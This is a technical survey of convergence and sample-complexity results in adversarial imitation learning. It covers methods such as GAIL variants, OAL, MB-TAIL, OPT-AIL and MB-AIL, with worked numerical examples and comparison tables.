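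If $p$ starts at 0.9 and $w$ at 0, with steps of size 0.1, $w$ has grown to about 0.4 by the time $p$ falls to 0.5, so $p$ overshoots to about 0.1. It then swings between 0.1 and 0.9 forever, completing a cycle every 63 rounds.

Averaging the policies fixes this. Over the first 1,000 rounds, the average of $p$ is within about 0.004 of 0.5, so a mixture of the past policies imitates the expert well. Regularising the cost also works, because subtracting $w^2/2$ from the objective pulls the weight back towards zero and shrinks the swings by about 5 percent per round.

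In longer tasks, the excess cost is generally not convex in the policy's parameters, and when the cost function is a neural network, it is not concave in the cost's parameters either. Learning can then stop at a bad policy. For example, the smallest two-layer network is $c=uvf$, with weights $u$ and $v$. If both weights are zero, changing only one leaves the cost at zero, so both of their gradients are zero. The policy's gradient is also zero because the cost is zero, so learning stops however bad the current policy is.

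This is an example of a *stationary point*, where all the gradients are zero, so further steps change nothing. A *global optimum* is a policy with the lowest possible worst-case objective. Convergence theorems also differ in the rate they guarantee. At a *linear* rate, each iteration multiplies the error by a constant below 1. At a *sublinear* rate, the error typically falls like $1/T$ or $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ iterations, so halving it takes two or four times as many iterations, respectively.

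### Linear-quadratic control

The earliest of these results, in *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2019), concerns a standard problem in control engineering. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, the cost is quadratic in both, and the policy is a matrix $K$ that sets the action in state $s$ to $-Ks$. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) points out that finding the best $K$ by gradient descent is a nonconvex problem even when the cost is known.

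Learning the cost and the policy at the same time makes convergence harder. A policy step that lowers the current cost function may raise the next one, so progress is no longer steady. A bad step can also destabilise the system. For example, if the state is a single number $s$ that becomes $1.2s+a$ after action $a$, the policy $a=-Ks$ keeps it stable only for $K$ between 0.2 and 2.2. Outside that range, the state grows without limit.

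Cai and colleagues avoid these problems with a strongly convex cost regulariser and a condition on the ratio of the two step sizes. The alternating updates then converge to a unique saddle point, which gives both the optimal policy and the cost function. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of it takes at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ iterations, and convergence is linear once the updates are close. The result covers only a very narrow setting, with linear policies and quadratic costs.

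### Kernel costs and stationary points

Chen and colleagues allowed general environments and smooth nonlinear policies. Their costs have the form $c_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot g(s,a)$, where $g$ is a fixed vector of $q$ features that approximates a kernel. Writing $\omega$ for the policy's parameters and $\mathbb E_\pi$ for the long-run average per step, they solve

$$\min_\omega\max_{\|\theta\|_2\le\kappa}\ \mathbb E_{\pi_\omega}[c_\theta]-\mathbb E_{\pi_E}[c_\theta]-\lambda H(\pi_\omega)-\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 .$$

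The quadratic penalty makes the objective curve downwards in $\theta$, so each policy has a single worst cost. The policy must change slowly enough for the cost to keep up. In the theorem, the policy's step size is at most $\mu/(30L+5)$ times the cost's, where $L$ measures how quickly the policy gradient can change. With $\mu=0.3$ and $L=1$, this ratio is less than a hundredth.

The objective may not fall from one round to the next, because the cost steps push it up. Chen and colleagues therefore track a *potential function*, which adds the squared lengths of recent steps to the objective, and show that it decreases apart from sampling noise. After a number of iterations proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, at least one iterate has squared gradients that sum to at most $\varepsilon$. Each iteration needs a batch of order $1/\varepsilon$ samples, so the total number of samples is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

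A small gradient does not guarantee a small gap. In the three-action example with basis functions $g$ and $f$, suppose the learner plays the second action with probability 0.998 and the other two with probability 0.001 each. Its gap is 0.61, close to the largest value in this example. But if the action probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$, the squared policy gradient under the worst cost is only about 0.000002, because actions that the learner rarely takes contribute almost nothing to it. Without an entropy term, this policy would count as nearly stationary under the theorem.

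In experiments on the acrobot, mountain car and hopper, Chen and colleagues approximated the kernel class with a randomly initialised network, training only its last layer. One cost step per round worked about as well as ten. Training the whole network gave slightly better policies, but was often unstable and took longer. All these runs updated the policy with PPO, which the theorem does not cover.

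### Nonlinear costs with a strongly concave objective

Guan and colleagues proved convergence to a global optimum for costs $c_\alpha$ that are nonlinear in their parameters $\alpha$. Their main assumption is that the objective, including a penalty $\psi(\alpha)$, is *strongly concave* in $\alpha$ for every policy, meaning it curves downwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic. For each policy, the objective then has one peak, which gradient ascent approaches at a linear rate.

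The algorithm takes on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ cost steps before each policy step, but this inner loop solves no planning problem. Four of the five versions store a separate probability for each state and action. For the projected and Frank–Wolfe versions, the proof shows that a policy far from the optimum always has a direction in which the worst-case objective falls quickly, so every stationary point is a global optimum.

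The versions differ in how they update the policy:

- *Projected gradient* changes the action probabilities directly, then moves them to the nearest valid ones.
- *Frank–Wolfe* moves part of the way towards the policy that the gradient favours most, so it needs no projection.
- *Trust-region* updates multiply each probability by an exponential of the action's estimated value. One version also rewards entropy.
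- *Natural gradient*, which Neu and Szepesvári used to update rewards, here updates the policy's parameters. It works for smooth nonlinear policies such as some networks.

The last column below sets every hidden constant to 1 and ignores logarithms.

| Policy update | Error after $T$ updates | Samples for error $\varepsilon$ | Updates for an error of 1, $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient | $1/((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt T)$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | $10^{12}$ |
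| Frank–Wolfe | $1/((1-\gamma)^3\sqrt T)$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Trust region | $1/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T)$ | $1/\varepsilon^3$ | $10^8$ |
| Trust region with entropy | $1/((1-\gamma)^3T)$ | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $10^6$ |
| Natural gradient | $1/((1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T)$ | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | $10^8$ |

Total costs reach 100 at this discount factor, so an error of 1 is not especially strict. The entropy term in the fastest version slightly changes the objective. Natural gradient also has an error that more updates do not remove. This error depends on how well the policy's gradients can represent the advantages of its actions. All the bounds apply to the average over the $T$ policies, not to the last one.

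If the learner can copy the expert, the objective cannot be strongly concave in $\alpha$ without a penalty $\psi$. When the two policies are equal, their expected costs cancel for every cost function, so the unpenalised objective is flat in $\alpha$. The assumption of strong concavity covers every policy, including this one, so $\psi$ must supply the curvature there. With a linear cost class, the unpenalised objective has no curvature at any policy. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a regulariser usually supplies it in practice.

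The penalty also changes what the learner minimises. Guan and colleagues' general bound on the worst-case gap is the error $\varepsilon$ plus the largest value of the penalty $\psi$ in the class. With linear costs, weights of length at most 1 and a penalty of $0.15\|w\|^2$, an error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.16. A direct calculation gives a tighter bound. The penalised objective equals the squared gap divided by 0.6 when the gap is small, so the gap is at most 0.077 and goes to zero with the error. But guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 requires an error of 0.00017. If the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, reaching that level takes 3,600 times as many updates as reaching an error of 0.01.

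For a nonlinear network, the penalty also has to outweigh the network's curvature. Let $L$ be the largest rate at which the gradient of a single cost can change with the weights. A quadratic penalty $\frac b2\|\alpha\|^2$ guarantees strong concavity only if $b$ exceeds $2L/(1-\gamma)$. With $L=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, $b$ must be above 200. For weights of length 1, the penalty and the general bound on the gap then both exceed 100, which makes the bound almost useless. Networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs, have no finite $L$ because their gradients jump.

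Zhou and colleagues penalise the squared values of the costs instead of the parameters. This penalty supplies the curvature their proof needs for any convex class of costs, but it does not supply curvature in the weights of a network. They warn that their faster rates apply to the penalised gap and do not carry over directly to the unpenalised gap.

### Very wide networks

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, did without strong concavity and proved global convergence for ReLU networks. The cost, the policy and the value function each use a two-layer network of the form

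$$u_W(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{l=1}^m b_l\max(0,W_l\cdot x),$$

where $x$ describes a state-action pair and $m$ is the *width*, or number of neurons. The signs $b_l$ stay fixed at their random starting values, and training may move the full set of weights $W$ by a distance of at most $B$.

If $m$ is very large, each neuron's weights move only about $B/\sqrt m$ on average, so for most inputs the neuron stays active or inactive, as it was at the start. While this pattern is fixed, the output is linear in $W$. The network then behaves almost like a linear class with many random basis functions, and the objective is almost concave in the cost's weights, with an error of order $B^{3/2}m^{-1/4}$.

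The algorithm alternates one gradient step on the cost with one natural-gradient step on the policy, and returns a mixture of all its policies. Over $T$ policy updates, the expected worst-case gap of this mixture falls like $1/\sqrt T$, apart from a bias due to the cost regulariser. This rate excludes the work within each update, which requires a batch size proportional to $T$ and a number of value-network training steps at least proportional to $m$.

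This rate is guaranteed when the width is of order $B^{10}T^6$. With $B=1$ and all constants set to 1, the guarantee requires $10^{12}$ neurons for 100 updates. A network with 100 neurons, the width of each hidden layer in GAIL's discriminator, would meet the condition for only two updates. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so smaller networks may still converge, though this result would not explain why.

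The theorem also requires the transition probabilities to be linear in an infinite family of random features, and every policy during training to visit the expert's states often enough. The second condition largely assumes away the exploration problem. In the tree-shaped task with one rewarding leaf, the constant in this condition can grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that ordinary networks do not stay in this nearly linear regime. When only the last layer is trained, their cost class is linear in its weights, and training the whole network changed both the scores and the stability. The evidence is limited to three tasks, but a theory in which the two classes behave alike would leave out the instability that needs explaining.

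Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) leave the same difficulty unresolved in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*. They maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations, using one value update and one cost update per round. With a wide enough network, they reach a global optimum within an error of $\varepsilon$ in order $1/\varepsilon^8$ steps, so halving the error takes 256 times as many steps. In their tests, the learner scored 5,075 on the half-cheetah from a single demonstration, against 5,098 for the expert. But these tests used cost networks with two hidden layers of only 64 neurons, and they name the required width as a limitation of the theory.

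### Reusing data from earlier policies

These analyses mostly assume that each cost update uses fresh data from the current policy. DAC instead draws on a buffer filled by many past policies, which biases the cost. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) proved that limited reuse is safe even without correcting this bias. The theorem covers costs with a separate value for each state, action and time step, and an appendix extends it to linear costs.

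The algorithm updates the cost with data from the $N$ most recent policies. It keeps each policy close to the previous one, so that the probabilities in any state change by at most order $|A|\sqrt{\log|A|/K}$ over one of the $K$ rounds. The $N$ policies therefore differ little if $N$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$. For a fixed $N$, the total excess cost over all rounds, under the worst cost function, is at most of order

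$$\sqrt{H^4|S|^2|A|K}+\sqrt{H^2|S||A|K}+\sqrt{H^4|A|^2(N-1)^2K}+\sqrt{\frac{H^3|S||A|K}{BN}},$$

ignoring logarithms, where $B$ is now the number of new trajectories per round. The four terms come from learning the policy, learning the cost, using old data and estimating averages from samples. Dividing by $K$ gives an average gap that falls like $1/\sqrt K$. A larger $N$ raises the third term and lowers the fourth, and the best balance is of order $(|S|/(H|A|B))^{1/3}$.

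In small grid worlds, a learner that reused data from 32 policies matched the expert after about 1,000 interactions, while one that used only fresh data needed 10,000 or more. Chen, Giammarino and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory because larger grids needed a larger $N$. However, the size of the effect does not fit the theory. For the 9-by-9 grid, which has 81 states, five actions and 27 steps, the formula gives 0.84 even with one trajectory per round, which would favour fresh data. The bound correctly shows that moderate reuse does not prevent convergence, but it is too loose to use for choosing $N$.

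The theorem also does not cover a buffer that keeps all past data, as DAC's can. Chen, Giammarino and colleagues report that this works in practice and believe a sharper analysis is needed. On three simulated robots, every amount of reuse they tried worked better than using only fresh data, but those runs used neural networks, which the theory does not cover.

### From the demonstrations to the expert

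Chen, Giammarino and colleagues assume unlimited demonstrations. With finite data, even a perfect optimiser matches only a sample of the expert's behaviour. The other half of Chen, Wang and colleagues' paper bounds the resulting error for any bounded, symmetric cost class, including neural networks.

Suppose there are $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps, and no cost exceeds $B_c$ in absolute value. Successive states are related, so $nH$ recorded pairs carry less information than $nH$ independent ones. The theorem assumes that the expert's behaviour has settled into a stationary pattern and that the influence of past states fades exponentially. It then uses an effective sample size $M=nH/\zeta$, where $\zeta$ grows with the time this fading takes. If the learner's policy $\hat\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest gap any available policy can achieve on the demonstrations, then with probability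 at least $1-p$,

$$\delta_{\mathcal C}(\hat\pi,\pi_E)-\inf_\pi\delta_{\mathcal C}(\pi,\pi_E)\le\varepsilon+O\!\left(B_c\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal N(\mathcal C,1/\sqrt M)}{M}}+B_c\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/p)}{M}}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal N(\mathcal C,1/\sqrt M)$ is the covering number of the class at accuracy $1/\sqrt M$, and the gap uses average cost per step.

The proof bounds the error in terms of $\Delta$, the largest difference, over all costs in the class, between the average cost in the demonstrations and the expert's true expected cost. Replacing the expert with the demonstrations changes any policy's gap by at most $\Delta$. This can make the learner look better by $\Delta$ and the best policy look worse by $\Delta$, so the total error is at most $2\Delta+\varepsilon$. To bound $\Delta$, Chen, Wang and colleagues cut each demonstration into blocks and treat the odd and even blocks separately.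 Blocks in the same group are far enough apart to be almost independent, so standard results for independent data apply. The bound does not depend on the size of the policy class, because only the expert's averages have to be estimated from the demonstrations.

A discriminator of limited size can generalise when exact matching cannot. Suppose an expert picks a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and the learner has 100 recorded choices. An unrestricted cost can be $-1$ on exactly those 100 numbers and $+1$ everywhere else. The expert's expected cost is then $1$, while the average cost of its demonstrations is $-1$. This gap of 2 is the largest possible, and more data never reduces it. If the class contains only the costs $wa$ with $|w|\le1$, where $a$ is the number chosen, the gap is the error in the sample mean, which is typically about 0.03 and falls like $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of recorded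 choices $n$.

For kernel costs with $q$ features, the main error term is of order $\sqrt{q\log M/M}$, leaving out bounds on the features and weights. For a network with $D$ layers of width $d$, whose weight matrices never stretch a vector, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2D\log\big(D\sqrt{dM}\big)}{M}}.$$

The network bound is far too loose for the data sizes in GAIL's experiments. With $d=100$, $D=3$ and 4,000 independent pairs, the number of pairs in GAIL's smallest humanoid dataset, the bound is about 7.5 if the hidden constant is 1, while the largest possible gap in this class is 2.8. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 36 million independent pairs.

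Shrinking the network lowers the bound but, as Chen, Wang and colleagues note, also makes the gap a weaker test of imitation. They also consider the broad class of all costs that change no faster than their inputs, for which a small gap means that the two behaviours are close. The logarithm of this class's covering number at accuracy $1/\sqrt M$ grows like $M^{k/2}$ for $k$-dimensional inputs. When $k > 2$, the bound therefore grows with the number of demonstrations, so the theorem gives no guarantee for this class.

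## Demonstrations and interaction needed as the class grows, 2020–2026

Chen, Wang and colleagues' bound covers only the number of demonstrations, and most convergence theorems assume that the learner already visits the states it needs. Another line of work avoids that assumption and gives both the number $N$ of demonstrations and the number $K$ of trial episodes that suffice for an imitation gap of $\varepsilon$. Episodes last $H$ steps and, unless stated otherwise, each step's cost or reward lies between 0 and 1, so the gap is at most $H$.

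### All costs on a finite set of states

Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, gave an algorithm (OAL) for the class of all bounded costs on a finite set of states and actions. In each round, OAL does the following:

1. Run the current policy for one episode and update the estimated transition probabilities.
2. Estimate the long-run cost of every action under the current cost function, with a discount for actions it has rarely tried.
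3. Shift probability towards the actions with low estimates.
4. Raise the cost of state-action pairs that the learner visits more often than the expert, lower the others, and clip the results to between 0 and 1.

The discount in step 2 is a form of *optimism*. An untested action looks cheap until the learner has tried it, so the learner explores. Averaged over $K$ episodes, the worst-case gap is at most of order

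$$\sqrt{\frac{H^4|S|^2|A|}{K}}+\sqrt{\frac{H^3|S||A|}{N}}.$$

The first term falls at the same $1/\sqrt K$ rate as in reinforcement learning with a known cost. Shani and colleagues found it surprising that handling every possible cost does not worsen this rate. One reason is that the learner explores to estimate the transition probabilities, which are the same for every cost.

The second term is the error from finite demonstrations, and it implies that $H^3|S||A|/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations are enough. Later papers instead list $H^2|S|/\varepsilon^2$, which holds for a deterministic expert, who uses only one action per state. With $N$ demonstrations from such an expert, the total error in the estimated visit frequencies at each step is about $\sqrt{|S|/N}$, and these errors add up over $H$ steps.

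The linear dependence on $H$ in this error is sometimes far too pessimistic. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which a wrong action leads to a bad state that the learner can never leave, as when a walking robot falls over. With known transitions, matching the expert's visit frequencies in these tasks gives a gap of order $\min\{1,\sqrt{|S|/N}\}$, however long the task is. A learner in a state missing from the demonstrations can still identify the right action, because any other action would keep it from matching the expert's later visits. If no state leads to any other, the learner can't use later visits this way, and the gap can again grow in proportion to $H$.

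*Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents MB-TAIL, a method that separates exploration from imitation. MB-TAIL first uses an existing technique, *reward-free exploration*, which gathers trajectories without any reward and builds a transition model that predicts the value of every policy under every reward to within a set error. A learner facing all rewards needs such a model. MB-TAIL then imitates the expert inside the model. If the model's error is $\varepsilon_1$, the error in the expert's estimated visit frequencies is $\varepsilon_2$ and the optimiser's error is $\varepsilon_3$, the imitation gap is at most $2\varepsilon_1+2\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_3$.

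MB-TAIL also needs fewer demonstrations, of order $H^{3/2}|S|/\varepsilon$, but only if the expert is deterministic. A single visit to a state then reveals the expert's action there. The learner can use the transition model to calculate how often the expert follows paths through visited states, and has to estimate frequencies from the demonstrations only for the remaining paths. Rajaraman and Han (2021) had proved in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that no method can in general need fewer than order $H^{3/2}/\varepsilon$ demonstrations, even with known transitions. MB-TAIL therefore has the best possible dependence on $H$ and $\varepsilon$, though the lower bound does not include the factor $|S|$.

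### From tables to linear and general classes

Bounds that grow with the number of states, $|S|$, are useless when there are many or infinitely many states. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced $|S|$ with a number of features, $d$, in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*. Their algorithm, OGAP, assumes that every reward in the class is a weighted sum of $d$ known functions of state and action, and that each transition probability is a weighted sum of $d$ known functions of the state, action and next state.

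BRIG, the algorithm in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions*, uses a different linear structure, in which the transition probability is the inner product of $d$ known features of the current state and action with $d$ unknown functions of the next state. The long-run value of any policy is then linear in the known features, so BRIG can estimate it by linear regression.

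OPT-AIL, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, allows general reward and value classes, including nonlinear ones. The table gives the leading terms they list for all five methods. The last column sets $H=20$ and $\varepsilon=1$ and ignores constants. It uses a grid of 81 states with four actions for the first two rows, $d=10$ for the next two, and a thousand reward functions, a million value functions and $d_{\mathrm{GEC}}=10$ for OPT-AIL.

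| Method | Main assumptions | Demonstrations | Trial episodes | Example: demonstrations; episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAL | Finite states and actions | $H^2\lvert S\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | 32,400; 4.2 billion |
| MB-TAIL | Finite states and actions, deterministic expert | $H^{3/2}\lvert S\rvert/\varepsilon$ | $H^3\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | 7,200; 210 million |
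| OGAP | Linear rewards; transitions a weighted sum of known functions | $H^3d^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 800,000; 160 million |
| BRIG | Linear rewards; transitions linear in known features | $H^2d/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4d^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 4,000; 160 million |
| OPT-AIL | Realisable rewards and values, Bellman completeness, low eluder coefficient | $H^2\log\mathcal N(\mathcal R)/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4d_{\mathrm{GEC}}\log(\mathcal N(\mathcal Q)\mathcal N(\mathcal R))/\varepsilon^2$ | 2,760; 33 million |

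Here $\mathcal N(\mathcal R)$ and $\mathcal N(\mathcal Q)$ are the covering numbers of the reward and value classes at a single time step, and $d_{\mathrm{GEC}}$ measures how hard the task is to explore. The examples cannot be used to rank the methods because they describe different tasks, but they show how far these guarantees are from practical numbers.

### How OPT-AIL works

Let $V_r(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, and let $r^*$ be the true reward. In round $k$, OPT-AIL picks a reward $r_k$ and then a policy $\pi_k$. At the end it returns a mixture $\bar\pi$ that plays each of the $K$ policies equally often. Adding and subtracting the gap under $r_k$ splits the imitation gap into two parts:

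$$V_{r^*}(\pi_E)-V_{r^*}(\bar\pi)=\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k}\Big[\big(V_{r^*}(\pi_E)-V_{r^*}(\pi_k)\big)-\big(V_{r_k}(\pi_E)-V_{r_k}(\pi_k)\big)\Big]}_{\text{reward error}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k}\big[V_{r_k}(\pi_E)-V_{r_k}(\pi_k)\big]}_{\text{policy error}}.$$

The reward error is large if the expert outperforms the learner by more under the true reward than under the chosen rewards. The policy error is large if the learner does badly under the rewards it was given.

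OPT-AIL controls the reward error by choosing $r_k$ with a *no-regret* rule. This guarantees that, on average, the chosen rewards separate the expert from the learner almost as well as the best single reward in the class, picked in hindsight. Since the class contains $r^*$, they also do almost as well as $r^*$. One such rule picks the reward that maximises the total gap between the expert and all earlier policies, minus a regulariser.

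The demonstrations are used only to estimate the expert's total reward under each reward function in the class. By Hoeffding's inequality, $N$ demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's average reward at one step to within about $\sqrt{\log\mathcal N(\mathcal R)/N}$, simultaneously for every reward function in the class. Summing this error over $H$ steps and setting the total equal to $\varepsilon$ gives $N=H^2\log\mathcal N(\mathcal R)/\varepsilon^2$.

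The policy error is a reinforcement learning problem whose reward changes every round. OPT-AIL solves it by choosing a value function $Q$ from the class $\mathcal Q$ to minimise

$$\sum_{h=1}^H\Big[E_h(Q_h,Q_{h+1})-\min_{Q'\in\mathcal Q_h}E_h(Q',Q_{h+1})\Big]-\lambda\max_aQ_1(s_1,a),$$

where $E_h(Q',Q_{h+1})$ adds up, over all recorded transitions at step $h$, the squared difference between $Q'(s,a)$ and the target $r_k(s,a)+\max_{a'}Q_{h+1}(s',a')$. The policy $\pi_k$ then takes the action with the highest $Q$. Old transitions stay useful after the reward changes, because the learner only has to recompute the targets.

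Subtracting the minimum removes errors that no value function could avoid. Suppose an action leads to a next state worth 0 or 10 with equal probability. The correct value, 5, still has a squared error of 25 on every recorded transition. The minimum error is also 25, so the difference is zero.

The last term in the objective favours value functions that predict a high total reward from the starting state $s_1$. The true optimal values fit the data almost perfectly, so the chosen $Q$ predicts at least about as much reward as the optimal policy earns under $r_k$, and therefore at least about as much as the expert earns. If $\pi_k$ earns much less than predicted, $Q$ must be inconsistent somewhere along the path of $\pi_k$. Running $\pi_k$ adds that path to the data, so later fits account for the inconsistency. The *generalised eluder coefficient* $d_{\mathrm{GEC}}$ limits how often such large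 shortfalls can occur.

### A thousand rewards, a million rewards and a linear class

For $H=20$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the leading term in the number of demonstrations is $400\log\mathcal N(\mathcal R)$. In the linear rows below, the features and the weight vector have length at most 1, and the covering number is $(1+2/\rho)^d$. The accuracy is $\rho=1/4{,}000$, roughly what the theorem requires when $d_{\mathrm{GEC}}=10$.

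| Reward class at each step | Logarithm of covering number | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rewards | 6.9 | 2,760 |
| 1,000,000 rewards | 13.8 | 5,530 |
| Linear, 10 features | 90 | 36,000 |
| Linear, 100 features | 899 | 360,000 |

Making a finite list a thousand times longer only doubles the number of demonstrations needed. In a linear class, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of features, and each feature adds about 9 to the logarithm. By this measure, a linear class with two features is larger than a list of a million rewards. BRIG's figure of 4,000 demonstrations for ten features leaves out this factor of 9 because its bound omits logarithmic factors. If every weight of a neural network added as much as a linear feature, a network with 30,000 weights would need 108 million demonstrations.

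The reward class affects the number of trial episodes in three ways. First, the bound includes the term $\log\mathcal N(\mathcal R)$. In the example above, going from a thousand to a million rewards raises the bound from 33 to 44 million episodes. Second, the value class may have to grow as well, and if it too becomes a thousand times larger, the bound rises to 55 million. Third, $d_{\mathrm{GEC}}$ is defined over the worst sequence of rewards and value functions in the two classes, so adding members can raise it but not lower it.

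On finite sets of states, the number of demonstrations OPT-AIL needs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon$ for the more specialised MB-TAIL. Xu, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a general class can achieve the $1/\varepsilon$ rate. On BRIG's linear problems, OPT-AIL needs as many demonstrations as BRIG and $H^5d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which is fewer than BRIG's bound when $d$ exceeds $H$.

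### OPT-AIL with neural networks

The practical version of OPT-AIL replaces both exact optimisations with gradient steps on neural networks and uses a gradient penalty as the reward regulariser. Like DAC, it trains the reward on all past trajectories. This is intended in OPT-AIL, because the no-regret rule compares the expert with all earlier policies, whereas in DAC it looked like a bias. This explains why reusing old data can work, although the guarantee applies to the mixture of all policies, not the last one.

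Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks, using 1, 4, 7 or 10 demonstrations, 500,000 interactions per run and five random seeds. They compared it with cloning, IQ-Learn, FILTER, HyPE and one other method, and it matched or beat all five on every task. With a single demonstration, only OPT-AIL reached expert or near-expert scores on three of the tasks: spinning an object with a finger, running on two legs and hopping on one.

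Success with one demonstration is far better than the theorem guarantees. The tests did not vary the size of the reward network, so they do not show whether a larger class needs more data.

Shani and colleagues compared linear and neural-network costs in a deep version of OAL, using simulated robots and ten demonstrations. Both versions outperformed GAIL, and the linear one did almost as well as the network. This contradicts Ho and Ermon's explanation that linear classes fail on such robots because they rarely contain the true cost. Shani and colleagues point out that a linear cost may lead to the optimal policy even if it cannot represent the true cost. Their training method and demonstrations differed from Ho and Ermon's, so the earlier failures may also have had other causes.

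### Learning the transitions instead of the values

The value function that OPT-AIL learns depends on the reward, but the transition probabilities do not. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) used this independence in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* to design an algorithm called MB-AIL. It chooses rewards with the same kind of no-regret rule as OPT-AIL. It then keeps every transition model whose likelihood on the recorded data is close to the highest, and picks the pair of policy and model with the highest predicted total reward.

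The bounds depend on how much total rewards vary from one episode to the next. Let $\sigma_E^2$ be the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any reward in the class, and $\sigma^2$ the same for any policy the algorithm might choose. Li and colleagues scale total rewards to at most 1. Converted to rewards of at most 1 per step, the bounds are of order

$$N=\frac{\sigma_E^2\log\mathcal N(\mathcal R)}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{H\log\mathcal N(\mathcal R)}{\varepsilon},\qquad K=\frac{H^2+\sigma^2L}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{HL}{\varepsilon},\qquad L=d_E\log\mathcal N(\mathcal P)+\log\mathcal N(\mathcal R),$$

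where $\mathcal P$ is the class of transition models, $\mathcal N(\mathcal P)$ is a close relative of its covering number, and $d_E$ is another measure of how hard exploration is.

Fewer samples are enough when the totals vary little, because their average is more accurate. For example, with a thousand rewards, $H=20$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the formula gives about 830 demonstrations if the expert's total is 0 or 20 with equal probability, which makes $\sigma_E^2$ 100. It gives about 166 if the standard deviation is 2. If the environment and the policies are deterministic, both variances are zero and the number of demonstrations grows only as $1/\varepsilon$.

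A larger class can raise the variance as well as the logarithm. In the three-action example, the expert takes the third action with probability 0.1. If the only rewards are multiples of $f$ between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 0.09. Allowing all rewards between 0 and 1 raises the maximum to 0.24, because the class then includes a reward that is 1 for the first action and 0 for the others, and the expert takes the first action with probability 0.6.

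The number of trial episodes depends much less on the size of the reward class in MB-AIL than in OPT-AIL, because MB-AIL uses one transition model for all rewards. In $K$, $\log\mathcal N(\mathcal R)$ is a separate term, whereas OPT-AIL's bound multiplies it by $H^4d_{\mathrm{GEC}}$. With $\sigma^2=100$ and the same $H$ and $\varepsilon$, going from a thousand to a million rewards adds about 830 episodes to MB-AIL's bound and 11 million to OPT-AIL's.

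This saving in interaction requires more computation. Finding the best combination of policy and model is a full planning problem in every round, so the theoretical algorithm has an inner loop again. The practical version trains seven network models and improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated trajectories. Li and colleagues compared it with OPT-AIL on three simulated robots, using 64 demonstrations and three random seeds:

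| Task | Expert score | OPT-AIL score | MB-AIL score | OPT-AIL steps | MB-AIL steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Walker | 4,637 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

The last two columns show roughly how many steps each method took to reach its own best performance. MB-AIL needed less than half as many steps on every task, and only MB-AIL came close to the expert on the humanoid.

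### Does a larger class have to need more demonstrations?

An upper bound that grows with the class does not prove that every method needs more data. Li and colleagues therefore also proved lower bounds, on a family of specially constructed tasks. Any algorithm that reaches a gap of $\varepsilon$ with probability at least one half needs on the order of

$$N\ge\max\Big\{\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ \sigma^2\log^2|\mathcal R|\Big\},\qquad K\ge\frac{\sigma^2\log^2|\mathcal P|}{\varepsilon^2}\,e^{-N}.$$

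The number of demonstrations MB-AIL needs therefore has the best possible dependence on the variance and $\varepsilon$, up to a factor of $\log|\mathcal R|$. The second term in the bound on $N$ contains the size of the class, but the theorem covers only values of $\varepsilon$ so small that the first term is larger. It therefore remains unproven that the number of demonstrations must grow with $\log|\mathcal R|$. Li and colleagues suspect that closing this gap is difficult, since the question is open even for finite sets of states. A class with a single reward needs no demonstrations, because the learner can maximise that reward directly.

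The claim that MB-AIL uses interaction optimally is narrower than it sounds, because the factor $e^{-N}$ in the bound on $K$ is close to 1 only when there are very few demonstrations. With $\sigma^2=100$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the first bound requires about 100 demonstrations if its constant is 1, and at $N=100$ the bound on $K$ is practically zero.

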